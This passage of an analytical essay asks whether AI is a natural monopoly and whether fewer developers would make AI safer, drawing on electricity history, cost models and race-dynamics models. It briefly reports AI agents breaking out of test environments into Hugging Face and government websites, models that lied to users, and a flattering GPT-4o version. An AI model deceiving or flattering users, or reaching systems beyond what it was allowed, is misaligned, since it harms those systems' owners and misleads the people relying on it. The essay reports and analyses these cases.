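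The case for a local electricity monopoly depended on the cost of duplicating wires, but AI companies reach their customers over the existing internet. Karpathy notes that someone can have six AI providers and switch between them because software does not compete for physical space. The main argument for giving each supplier an exclusive territory therefore does not apply to AI. If AI is a natural monopoly, it must be for another reason, such as the cost of training.

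AI services have no technical need for an equivalent of the grid operator. An imbalance on a grid affects everyone connected to it, but an AI company with too many requests can make its own customers wait without slowing its competitors' machines. Any argument for a central AI authority therefore has to rest on safety or politics.

An electric utility measures how much power customers use but usually knows little about what they use it for. An AI provider receives each request and can store it, refuse it or change the answer. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could degrade answers, without notice, for users who appeared to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. In the fuller version of Altman's March remark that Pietschmann quotes, customers would use metered intelligence "for whatever they want", but they could do so only if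 the provider allowed it.

Price control would therefore protect AI customers much less than it protected electricity customers. A commission could hold the price at cost, but the provider would still decide which questions to answer and how. Supporters of central control can cite the same difference in their favour, because an AI provider can refuse to help with a cyberattack, while a power company cannot tell whether a workshop is making furniture or weapons.

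An AI developer can use its best model, possibly before customers have access to it, to write code and run experiments for the next one, whereas buying more electricity did not help a utility design a better generator. A small lead in AI could therefore grow, and AI might never go through a pause like the one that let smaller power plants catch up with large ones. The size of this advantage is uncertain, since research also needs compute and time for experiments, and rival developers have capable models of their own.

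### Outages and shared faults

Even OpenAI has lost access to its own programming tool, Codex. Altman described the internal outage on a podcast hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe (transcript in Cheeky Pint, 2026, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*). Collison joked that everyone had forgotten how to code. Altman said it was not that bad, but that it had made him wonder what would happen if people couldn't code. He did not say how long the outage lasted or how much work it disrupted. Programmers can only go back to writing code by hand if they stay in practice.

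Karpathy called a spate of outages in 2025 an "intelligence brownout". ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, wrote that outages were common but that it was unusual for all three services to fail at once. Anthropic first reported errors at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. OpenAI's outage began at about 7:43 a.m. with a routing error, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). All three companies had reported fixes by shortly after 10 a.m.

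SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, had an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "compute partners". Anthropic rents SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre for $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). The Memphis failure could therefore have affected Claude too, but Anthropic blamed only an unspecified infrastructure problem. Some observers suggested that people who could not use Claude or Grok then overloaded ChatGPT. The timing fits, but a routing error can happen without extra traffic, and Xinhua found no public confirmation that the outages had a common cause.

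The morning also showed the limits of switching between models. Karpathy had used Cursor, a programming tool that offers several companies' models in a drop-down menu, as an example of how easy switching was. On 3 September Cursor also had problems, which it blamed on Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Schoon (2026), in *It's not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down*, noted that Google never reported an official outage of Gemini. A business that had arranged to use Gemini as a backup could probably have kept working. But a backup is much less useful if its owner rents machines in the same data centre as the main supplier, and customers may not know whether it does.

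Two competing services had a confirmed common fault in November 2026, when Microsoft 365 failed. According to Mint's *Anthropic Claude AI down, Status update*, the failure disrupted the connector that lets Claude read a customer's email, calendar and files, and ChatGPT's Microsoft connector had errors at the same time. Claude also had two wider outages on 13 November, each lasting two hours or more. Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day* reports that Anthropic did not attribute those to Microsoft.

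Customers notice an outage immediately, but they may not notice a wrong answer from an AI model. Karpathy recalled models answering that 9.11 was greater than 9.9, an error that anyone relying on them could have repeated. Suppose 100 law firms each have a 1% chance of misreading a new kind of contract. If their lawyers make mistakes independently, on average one firm gets it wrong and the other 99 may notice. If all the firms rely on one model with the same 1% chance of error, there is a 99% chance that none gets it wrong and a 1% chance that they all do. The average number of mistakes is the same, but when the model is wrong, there is no firm with the correct reading to notice the mistake.

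A central provider can at least correct a fault for all its customers at once. With an open-weight model, each user has to install the correction, and some never will. Shared faults can also occur under decentralised control if most people choose the same software. On Cheeky Pint, Altman discussed serious vulnerabilities that AI models had found in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The vulnerabilities had apparently gone unnoticed for 20 years. No single company controls PHP and anyone can inspect its code, but every website that ran the faulty code had the same weakness.

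## Will the cost of AI leave only a few suppliers?

If one AI company could serve everybody more cheaply than several could, the likeliest reason would be the cost of training. Economists have a formal test for natural monopoly. Let C(q) be the lowest cost at which a single firm can produce a quantity q. The market is a natural monopoly at that quantity if, for every way of splitting q between firms that produce q₁, q₂ and so on up to qₙ,

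C(q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₙ)

A simplified AI company pays a fixed cost F to train its model and then c for each answer, so q answers cost C(q) = F + cq. Two companies that each train a model spend 2F + cq in total to supply the same q answers, however they divide the customers. A single company would save F, so this market passes the test whenever F is greater than zero.

The size of the saving from having one supplier matters more than whether the market meets the formal test for a natural monopoly. Suppose training a model costs $10 billion and serving all users costs $1 billion. One company can supply the market for $11 billion, and a second that trains its own model raises the total by 91%, to $21 billion. If training instead costs $1 billion and serving costs $10 billion, the second company raises the total by only 9%, to $12 billion. Both markets meet the formal test, but in the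 second case competition could easily save customers more than the extra $1 billion spent on training.

A market can also fail the test if companies become harder to run as they grow. If this adds a cost of dq², one company spends F + cq + dq², while two companies of equal size together spend 2F + cq + dq²/2. Two companies are cheaper when dq²/2 is greater than F.

### Training costs, user data and chips

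In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), the law professor Tejas Narechania argued that AI tends towards monopoly. Training takes a great deal of computation and each answer takes little, so the average cost of an answer keeps falling as a company gains customers. Training a $10 billion model adds $1 to the cost of each answer if the model gives 10 billion answers, but only 1 cent if it gives a trillion. Narechania also argued that the company with the first application in a market collects data from real customers before anyone else can. It can use the data to improve the product, which brings in more customers and more data.

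In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra also point to economies of scope, since one general model can serve many different markets. They find fierce competition among the leading developers but worry that one of them might come to dominate the market for models, or that companies might use their strength in chips or cloud computing to do so.

Chips and data centres need a lot of capital. West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier. The Columbia economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expects American data-centre spending to reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. That is 3.63% of GDP a year, compared with 2.24% for the railways between 1870 and 1890, according to Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption*.

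Narechania conceded that the fixed costs of software were small compared with those of a power plant and a grid, so competition wasted less. This is much less true of frontier AI now. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, although much of that went on serving customers.

### Are training costs really a barrier?

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that the market for general-purpose models is competitive and will probably stay so. They leave out chips and cloud computing, which they accept are considerably more concentrated.

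OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the best model within a span of two or three years. Prices have also fallen. In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model from $10 to $2 per million input tokens. That August, it charged $1.25 for GPT-5, a more capable model.

Today's low prices are weaker evidence about the future, because companies may be selling at a loss to win customers. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* reports discounts of up to 75% in the summer of 2026 and describes the price war as a bet that the survivors will dominate the market and collect monopoly profits.

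Goldstein and Salib also point to two newcomers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which overtook Google even though in 2017 it had money, data centres and the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Both relied partly on money from large technology companies. According to the L.A. Times' *The Jensen Huang affair is a warning against market concentration* (2026), Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI and guaranteed $105 billion for its data centres. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, argues that cloud companies take shares in developers that then spend heavily on their cloud services, and that these deals tie the most promising newcomers to the firms they might have displaced. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier with large companies' help, so their success does not show that a newcomer could do so alone.

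Goldstein and Salib argue that training costs should be compared with the size of the market. They use rough figures of $1 billion to train GPT-5, $5 billion a year to serve ChatGPT's users and more than $13 billion in revenue for 2025. In the formula above, a second company with the same training bill would raise total costs from $6 billion to $7 billion, or 17%. But a frontier developer also has to pay for research, experiments and failed training runs, and it must soon start on its next model. If those fixed costs come to $5 billion a year for each company, the second company raises the total from $10 billion to $15 billion, or 50%.

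They also compare AI to a factory that makes table-tennis balls. Once the first factory is running at capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next one more cheaply than the first firm could. The comparison fits AI poorly, because a developer that runs out of capacity needs more chips but doesn't have to train the model again, while a newcomer has to pay for both chips and training.

### How quickly training becomes cheaper

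Goldstein and Salib put most weight on fast following, in which a company waits for others to push the frontier forward and then builds a similar model for less. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training to a given level of ability halves every eight months:

cost after t months = original cost × 2^(−t/8)

By this formula, a model that cost $10 billion would cost about $7.1 billion to match after four months, $5.9 billion after six months and $1.25 billion after two years. Better training methods can therefore make a two-year-old model cheap to match, but they cannot explain Goldstein and Salib's claim that matching the leader is cheap after six months. A follower six months behind needs other savings, such as distillation or a smaller research programme.

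Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose V3 model cost just over $5 million to train and comfortably beat GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. V3 appeared 21 months after GPT-4, and the formula predicts a cost of about $16 million by then, so DeepSeek did better than the trend. Critics object that the $5 million leaves out the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about the same money. That helps a company match V3, but to match next year's best model it must do new research or wait for somebody to publish the method.

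They also argue that a follower with much less compute can come close to the leader, because ability grows slowly with compute. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated in 2020 that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would then have a loss only about 12% higher (10^0.05 ≈ 1.12).

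A small difference on one measure can matter a lot to a customer, though. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such tasks, while one that is right 98% of the time finishes 13%. Customers who want short answers may hardly notice the difference, but those who want long jobs done without supervision have a good reason to pay for the best model.

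### User data and different products

The argument from user data has weakened since Narechania made it. Goldstein and Salib explain that developers now make much of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Engineers can create these problems without user data. Too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering.

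Customers can still give a large company another advantage. Kshirsagar points out that a company selling access to a model can see which of its customers' applications are growing and then launch competing ones. Building thousands of training problems for reinforcement learning is also expensive, and it costs the same whether a company has a million users or a billion. Reinforcement learning has therefore replaced some of the advantage of having more data with another fixed cost.

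Goldstein and Salib's last point about competition is that AI products differ. Some people prefer Claude's manner or the code it writes, others prefer ChatGPT, and many pay for both. If customers want different things, even the company with the lowest costs may not win all of them.

### Would a few competing companies be enough?

Even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib would leave it alone for now. Under utility-style regulation, officials would have to approve one company's products and prices, and experts disagree too much about the future of AI for anyone to choose the right research in advance. Goldstein and Salib think about four frontier developers may be close to ideal. A developer can earn high profits while it leads, but followers soon compete them away.

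Whether a company can recover the cost of a frontier model depends on how long its lead lasts. If a model costs $10 billion and rivals match it after four months, the company must earn $2.5 billion a month above its running costs to recover the money before then. Loyal customers and long contracts give it more time. Goldstein and Salib treat fast following by rivals as protection against monopoly, and it does protect buyers of older models. But very fast following could still drive companies out of frontier research, leaving fewer willing to pay for the next model.

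Control can also be quite centralised when companies compete in the economist's sense. Goldstein and Salib sketch a scenario for 2045 in which four AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion a year and a profit margin of only 1%. None can overcharge, but together they run about 6% of the world economy, and Goldstein and Salib expect them to be immensely powerful.

Safety rules may also add to fixed costs. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, raised this objection to a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for audits and risk assessments. If compliance costs $50 million, it adds 0.5% to the cost of a $10 billion model and 50% to the cost of a $100 million one. Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting smaller models, but any dangerous ones among them would then be unregulated.

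### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, which is strong evidence that the frontier developers cannot keep an ability to themselves for long. But the estimate is an average over many tests, and it compares only released models. Axios reports that Anthropic has pushed back its release schedule for frontier models, and that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. If the best internal model were three months ahead of anything on sale, open-weight models would be about seven months behind it.

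Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is one way to catch up cheaply. A million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $75,000 at $15 per million tokens. A developer that does this avoids much of the expensive trial and error needed to train the stronger model to answer well.

In 2023 Taori and colleagues at Stanford built Alpaca by training a Meta model on 52,000 examples written by one of OpenAI's models. The examples cost less than $500 and the training less than $100, but Meta had already spent far more to train the original model. Gudibande and colleagues, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), found that models made this way could sound like ChatGPT and impress human raters but closed little of the gap in knowledge and ability. Improving the underlying model helped more than adding imitation data.

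Later results were better, at least for reasoning. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that a model with 32 billion parameters (weights) solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition after training on answers from the company's much larger R1 model. The same starting model reached only 47% when DeepSeek trained it directly with reinforcement learning. The gain was large because the questions were similar to those R1 was good at, and the base model already had the necessary knowledge.

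A developer can make distillation harder by limiting accounts, hiding its model's reasoning or banning the practice in its terms, but none of these is fully reliable while it sells the model's answers to the public. To stop distillation completely, it would have to keep the model to itself and give up the revenue that would have paid for training.

### When a short lead is valuable

A four-month lead could matter a great deal in AI, unlike in most industries, if the leader can use its best model to speed up research on the next one. Suppose the leader's new model triples the speed of its research, and a follower needs four months to build an equivalent. In those four months, the leader makes as much progress as it would previously have made in a year. The follower then triples its own speed and stays four months behind, but the gap in ability is now three times as large.

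If each new model speeds up research further, the leading developer's advantage over its rivals keeps growing. *Of Miracles and Moats*, a Not Boring newsletter essay about Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, describes the optimistic case for the company as a widening lead in a market where the winner might take everything. It also describes a case where language models become a commodity and Anthropic has to sell itself to a larger company.

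The example makes two doubtful assumptions. It assumes that the pace of research triples, which would happen only if experiments sped up as well. It also assumes that the follower gets no help until it has caught up, but the follower could rent the leader's model as soon as it goes on sale. A developer that uses a model internally for months before releasing it keeps more of the advantage, so its release policy can matter as much as its training budget.

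### How much AI can people run on their own machines?

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2025) measured how well small open models on laptops and similar machines could replace large ones in data centres. It tested more than 20 models on eight kinds of chip, using a million real chat and reasoning queries, and recorded accuracy, energy use and speed.

In *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, some of the same researchers (Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues) report that the small models answered 88.7% of the queries correctly. The models' accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, because better models raised it 3.1-fold and better chips a further 1.7-fold. Data-centre chips running the same model were still at least 1.4 times as efficient.

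The test covered single questions, each with a single reply. It left out long conversations and jobs in which a model works for hours with other software, which businesses often pay for. Many chat requests also have no one right answer, so accuracy depends on how the researchers judged the replies. The figure is for a group of models answering different queries, so a household with one small model would probably do worse.

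Local models could answer most requests and still do a small share of the work, because hard requests can need many more tokens. Suppose a company sends 1,000 requests a day, of which 887 are simple and need 1,000 tokens each, and 113 are hard and need 100,000 each. If local models handled all the simple requests, they would answer 88.7% of the total but produce only about 7% of the tokens.

Splitting the simple queries between local models and the data centre saves energy and money. Dunnmon and colleagues describe a router, software that sends each query to the smallest local model able to answer it, or to the data centre if none can. Compared with sending every query to the data centre, the router cut energy use by 64% and cost by 59%.

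They estimate that Americans own 70 to 80 million personal computers with AI chips, which sit idle for most of the day. Using them could add 30 to 40% to the country's capacity for running AI models without the wait for new grid connections. The essay reports that developers have cancelled $18 billion of American data-centre projects and delayed another $46 billion amid local opposition.

The percentage that people's own computers add to data-centre capacity will shrink unless people buy new computers as fast as companies build data centres. If data-centre capacity doubles in seven months, as the world's AI capacity recently has, the same computers would add only 15 to 20%. They also would not help much with frontier training, which needs thousands of chips in constant, very fast communication.

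The company that writes a hybrid system's router also has some control, since it can decide when a user's questions go to a data centre.

### What would be left after a bust

Power stations kept running for decades after Insull's collapse. Kshirsagar doubts that an AI bust would leave anything as useful, because he puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years. Spread evenly over forty years, a $12 billion power station costs $300 million a year. Spread over three years, $12 billion worth of chips costs $4 billion a year, and then the owner has to buy more.

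Kshirsagar argues that a newcomer who bought a bankrupt company's two-year-old chips could not compete with Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, which can afford to keep replacing theirs. This is probably overstated. Anthropic rents SpaceX's Colossus 1, which opened in 2024 and still contains many chips from then. Old chips are valuable when new ones are scarce, though their price would fall if demand collapsed. The buildings and power connections last much longer than the chips, and open-weight models don't wear out. Kshirsagar suggests that these models could be what remains useful after an AI bust.

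Short-lived equipment may also help newcomers. The owner of a paid-off power station can undercut a competitor that has just built one. But an AI company with three-year-old chips has to buy new ones at about the same time as everyone else, so its past spending protects it less.

Tom Wheeler (2026), a former head of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that an AI collapse like those of the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Railways are a strong precedent. After the financial panic of 1873 the American rail industry consolidated, and by the early 1900s seven groups controlled two thirds of the track, according to Kshirsagar.

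AI developers have made commitments that would be very hard to meet in a downturn. Common Dreams' *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?* reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing disclosed about $657 billion of infrastructure deals, including $498 billion that it cannot cancel even if it never uses the capacity. If its revenue fell far enough, it might have to sell itself to one of its suppliers. Ferguson's *Jensen Huang and the Great Man Theory of AI* recounts that investors were already nervous in November 2026, when the Nasdaq share index fell to 18% below its high.

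The largest companies could suffer too. Sharma warns that because the cloud companies own large stakes in AI developers, one failure could spread to others. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* argues that leading firms often give way to upstarts when technology bubbles burst. It gives the example of the early electric-light companies, the biggest of which changed hands. But a change of control can make an industry more concentrated, as when Edison's company merged with its rival Thomson-Houston in 1892 to form General Electric.

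Insull's collapse forty years later had the opposite result because of the 1935 Act. Without that law, the surviving holding companies could have bought the utilities of those that went bankrupt.

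## Would fewer developers build powerful AI more safely?

A bust could leave fewer AI developers than there are now, and some people who worry about safety would welcome that. Developers may neglect safety for fear of falling behind competitors, a pattern called race dynamics. Even if nobody hurries, each extra developer adds another chance of a disastrous mistake.

### How competition can make careful teams take risks

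*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

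The teams' choices also depend on two fixed numbers. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is large, capability usually decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. The other number, e, is the teams' enmity. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

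Suppose five teams compete, µ is 2, e is 1, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all five choose complete safety, each has a 20% chance of success and there is no risk of disaster. But if one team cuts its safety to 0.8, its chance of finishing first rises to 30%, and its chance of success is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. The others then have a reason to cut their safety too. With n teams, nobody gains from a further cut once every team has reached

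s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or 1, if the formula gives more than 1. A small cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. The same cut costs the team ε/n, because it had a 1-in-n chance of winning anyway and would now win with a less safe AI. The formula gives the level of safety at which the gain equals the cost.

In the example s is 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60% and each team's chance of success has fallen from 20% to 8%. All five teams would be better off if they had all chosen complete safety, but any one of them would gain by breaking an agreement to do so.

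The risk also depends on what the teams know. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams (µ = 2, e = 1) | 5 teams (µ = 2, e = 1) | 2 teams (µ = 5, e = 0.5) | 5 teams (µ = 5, e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 3% | 1% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and its level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. It therefore takes more risk when the second team is close behind, and the top two are likely to be closer when there are more teams. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk. If capability matters a lot, extra teams can make the race slightly safer, because they make a weak team less likely to win.

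Frontier developers are probably closest to the public case, because they sell their models and anyone can compare them. But they keep their best internal models secret, so a developer may wrongly believe a rival is close behind and cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them. They also suggest secrecy about capabilities in some situations, though they warn that it can make trust harder to build.

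The model assumes that only the first AI matters and that any team can make its AI completely safe by working more slowly. Under these assumptions, a lone team would have no reason to cut safety, so its risk would be zero. The model leaves out the possibility that a developer tries to be careful and fails, as well as the influence of customers and regulators. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* suggested that developers may need some safety for their AI to be effective at all, in which case cutting it could slow them down. The model is a good explanation of why teams that all fear a disaster might still risk one, but its percentages are not estimates of the real danger.

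### When the most optimistic developer decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that numbers can be dangerous even if nobody is competing and everyone wants what is best for the world. Suppose each of n developers can take a dangerous step, such as publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a weapon. If each independently has a probability p of wrongly judging the step to be beneficial, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

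1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, this probability is 4.9% for five developers and 99.3% for 500. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because every other bidder thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*). Similarly, in the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic developer decides for everyone.

AI developers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because they read the same research, hire one another's staff and use similar tests. Suppose nine in ten dangerous steps look dangerous to everybody, while the tenth looks safe enough that each developer has a 10% chance of misjudging it. Each developer's average chance of error is still 1%, but the chance that at least one goes ahead is now 4.1% for five developers and 10% for 500. Reducing the number of developers still helps, but much less than in the first calculation.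 If all developers always made the same mistakes, the risk would be 1% however many there were.

Which developers remain can matter more than how many. Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance of misjudging a step and a fifth has a 20% chance. The risk that at least one makes that mistake is about 23%. Closing one of the careful developers lowers the risk only to 22%, while closing the careless one lowers it to 3.9%. A merger would help only if the new project kept the careful developers' standards. If it adopted the careless developer's standards, the risk would still be 20%.

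Bostrom and colleagues want people who could each act alone to share evidence, take a vote, or demand a higher expected benefit before doing so. They don't conclude that fewer people should be able to act. In 1974, American microbiologists worried about the safety of recombinant DNA research agreed to a moratorium, which held until they met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines. Vetoes cause the opposite problem, because if any one of several regulators can block a useful system, the most pessimistic one decides.

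Bostrom and colleagues also concede that many advances came from people who defied the majority, so it is not at all clear that more conformity would have made history better. A critical post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasises this concession. They reply that successes may simply be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier societies may have had too much deference to authority, which the curse helped to offset. The historical record is less reassuring about irreversible steps, such as releasing a model's weights.

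### One western project or several

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to reduce racing within the West because it would have no western competitors. But teams inside the project might still race each other, and a government could use regulation to slow several companies down. Competition can also improve safety, because companies have reason to examine one another's systems and publish safety research, and customers who can recognise a safer product may prefer it.

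Centralising American AI development could ease the race with China or intensify it. If the United States pooled its compute, it might gain a large enough lead to slow down when the technology became most dangerous. But China might pool its own compute in response, or try to hold the Americans back, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas might also slow a single project. If politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they could find it hard to pause even with a comfortable lead.

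A slower project is a disadvantage in a race with China, but a commenter on the post thought that slowness might be the best argument for centralising. The commenter gave the example of nuclear fusion, where many groups were making progress in the 1960s until one faction won most of the funding for a single reactor design. Others replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics, so the example is weak evidence that centralising slows progress. One of the post's authors also doubted that slowing a project down through bureaucracy would make it safer, since bureaucracy could make the staff less competent at safety work too.

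On security, a single project would have fewer systems to protect and could expect more help from the government. But it would also be a more attractive target, and it might be larger than the companies it replaced. For example, if three companies with 100 employees each became a project with 1,000, spies would have many more people to approach.

A commenter used invented numbers to compare the risk of theft from one project with the risk from three. If thieves have a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project and a 33% chance at each of three projects, they have about a 70% chance (1 − 0.67³) of succeeding at least once among the three. The three would be as safe as the single project only if the chance at each were about 21%. Like the unilateralist's curse, this calculation assumes independence, but three companies that used the same faulty software could all lose their weights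 in one attack. A co-author replied that the number of targets matters less than whether each is secure enough, and expected that the US government could protect two to five projects to a high standard.

Hadshar and Davidson still lean towards several projects because they fear concentrated power, but they are much more confident that the answer is unclear than that their preference is right. They write that it might be wrong if strong security proved possible for only one project, if regulation failed to restrain several companies, or if China did not speed up in response. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) at less than 10%. Someone who thought the risk was much higher could accept more concentrated power to reduce the chance of losing control. They think how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number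 of projects.

### Does one safe AI protect against an unsafe one?

In the most persistent objection, a commenter compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of safe and unsafe systems. More projects mean more draws, even if nobody is racing and every developer is equally careful. The commenter thought that one unsafe system could be fatal because destroying is easier than protecting, and that a safe system that arrived three months earlier would not help much.

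One author replied that a single good project might save the rest. It could publish a method for making AI safe, use its own AI to check other developers' systems, or produce convincing evidence that the usual training methods are dangerous. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved the problem, than one project with a 40% chance of solving it.

If each of five projects had an independent 40% chance of building a safe system, there would be a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) that at least one succeeded and a 99% chance (1 − 0.4⁵) that at least one failed. The chance of the world having both safe and unsafe systems would be 91%. A single project would have a 40% chance of producing a safe system and a 60% chance of producing an unsafe one with no safe system to counter it. Five projects would therefore be better than one if safe systems could contain unsafe ones, and worse if they couldn't.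 Nobody has tested this with AI that powerful.

The commenter also doubted that a company would give its best safety methods to competitors. In 2025, after several companies had released models that lied to users, he wrote that customers complained but kept using them. The author agreed that this was evidence against relying on consumer pressure, and said other conversations had made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but now thought two were probably better than six. The industry has five to eight frontier developers, so on this view a few mergers might make it safer, even though merging them all would not.

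Other comments were about stopping development. Someone who wanted to pause a single project would have fewer people to persuade, and its researchers could study a warning sign without worrying about a competitor. But the same few people could ignore the warning, and customers and governments would have no other developer to turn to.

### Faults that a single project could hide

The rivalry between Edison and Westinghouse drew attention to real electrical hazards, but a single AI project would have no rival to point out its hazards. Its staff could still speak out, but if a government ran the project, it could classify the work and prosecute anyone who revealed it.

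A single project's faults could also spread to every company that adapted its model. Having several developers protects less against shared faults if they train on similar data or copy one another through distillation. Competitors also have their own reasons to keep faults secret, since they can lose customers over an embarrassing one.

A case from 2026 shows that a leading developer with many rivals can still miss a serious problem in its own training. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes how OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what was in effect a shared message board. OpenAI found out only after its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. The break-in, rather than a rival, revealed the problem, so the case supports the argument that developers need outside scrutiny more than the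 argument that rivals will provide it.

### What the accidents of 2026 reveal about numbers

More than one developer's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software themselves) have reached outside systems without permission. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, citing the broadcaster Euronews, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents also broke into American and Australian government websites.

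Having only a handful of frontier developers did not prevent these accidents, which is evidence against relying on small numbers alone. But it doesn't show whether a single developer would have done better. Both companies were competing hard, so haste may have contributed, as the race model would predict. It may also be very difficult to keep capable agents inside a test environment, in which case a lone developer would have had accidents too. There is also no comparable industry with 50 frontier developers to show whether there would have been more accidents. The accidents at least cast doubt on the assumption that a developer can have complete safety simply by choosing it.

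### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. It described each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. This is some of the best evidence that race dynamics are real, because it comes from people who work under the pressure, though it can't show how many precautions they have skipped because of it.

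Dario Amodei had long argued that Anthropic could start a "race to the top" by showing that a careful company can succeed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) still hoped to make companies compete on safety, but he had concluded that developers must also slow the growth of their models' abilities. The four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast Discussed Creating a New* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that leading companies had also been privately discussing a new safety body. But eleven weeks after the endorsements, Axios found no new laws and no real enforcement.

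On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had caused the delay. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, monitoring and related work. It also began training sensitive models on isolated computers and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued and would make up for part of the lost time.

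The delay shows that a leading developer can slow down a little without waiting for its competitors. In the race model's public case, a leader that is far enough ahead can choose more safety, so a short delay is consistent with the model. A six-week delay is weak evidence about whether Anthropic would wait if a competitor were about to overtake it. Investors did not punish the company. Its shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, though a broker also recommended them that day and an index provider added them to its index.

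Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it. The legislation he proposes would, among other things, make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. This would slow the feedback that lets a small lead grow. Axios reports that he also wants the government to be able to block training runs and releases. In a memo the same day, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing the next threshold.

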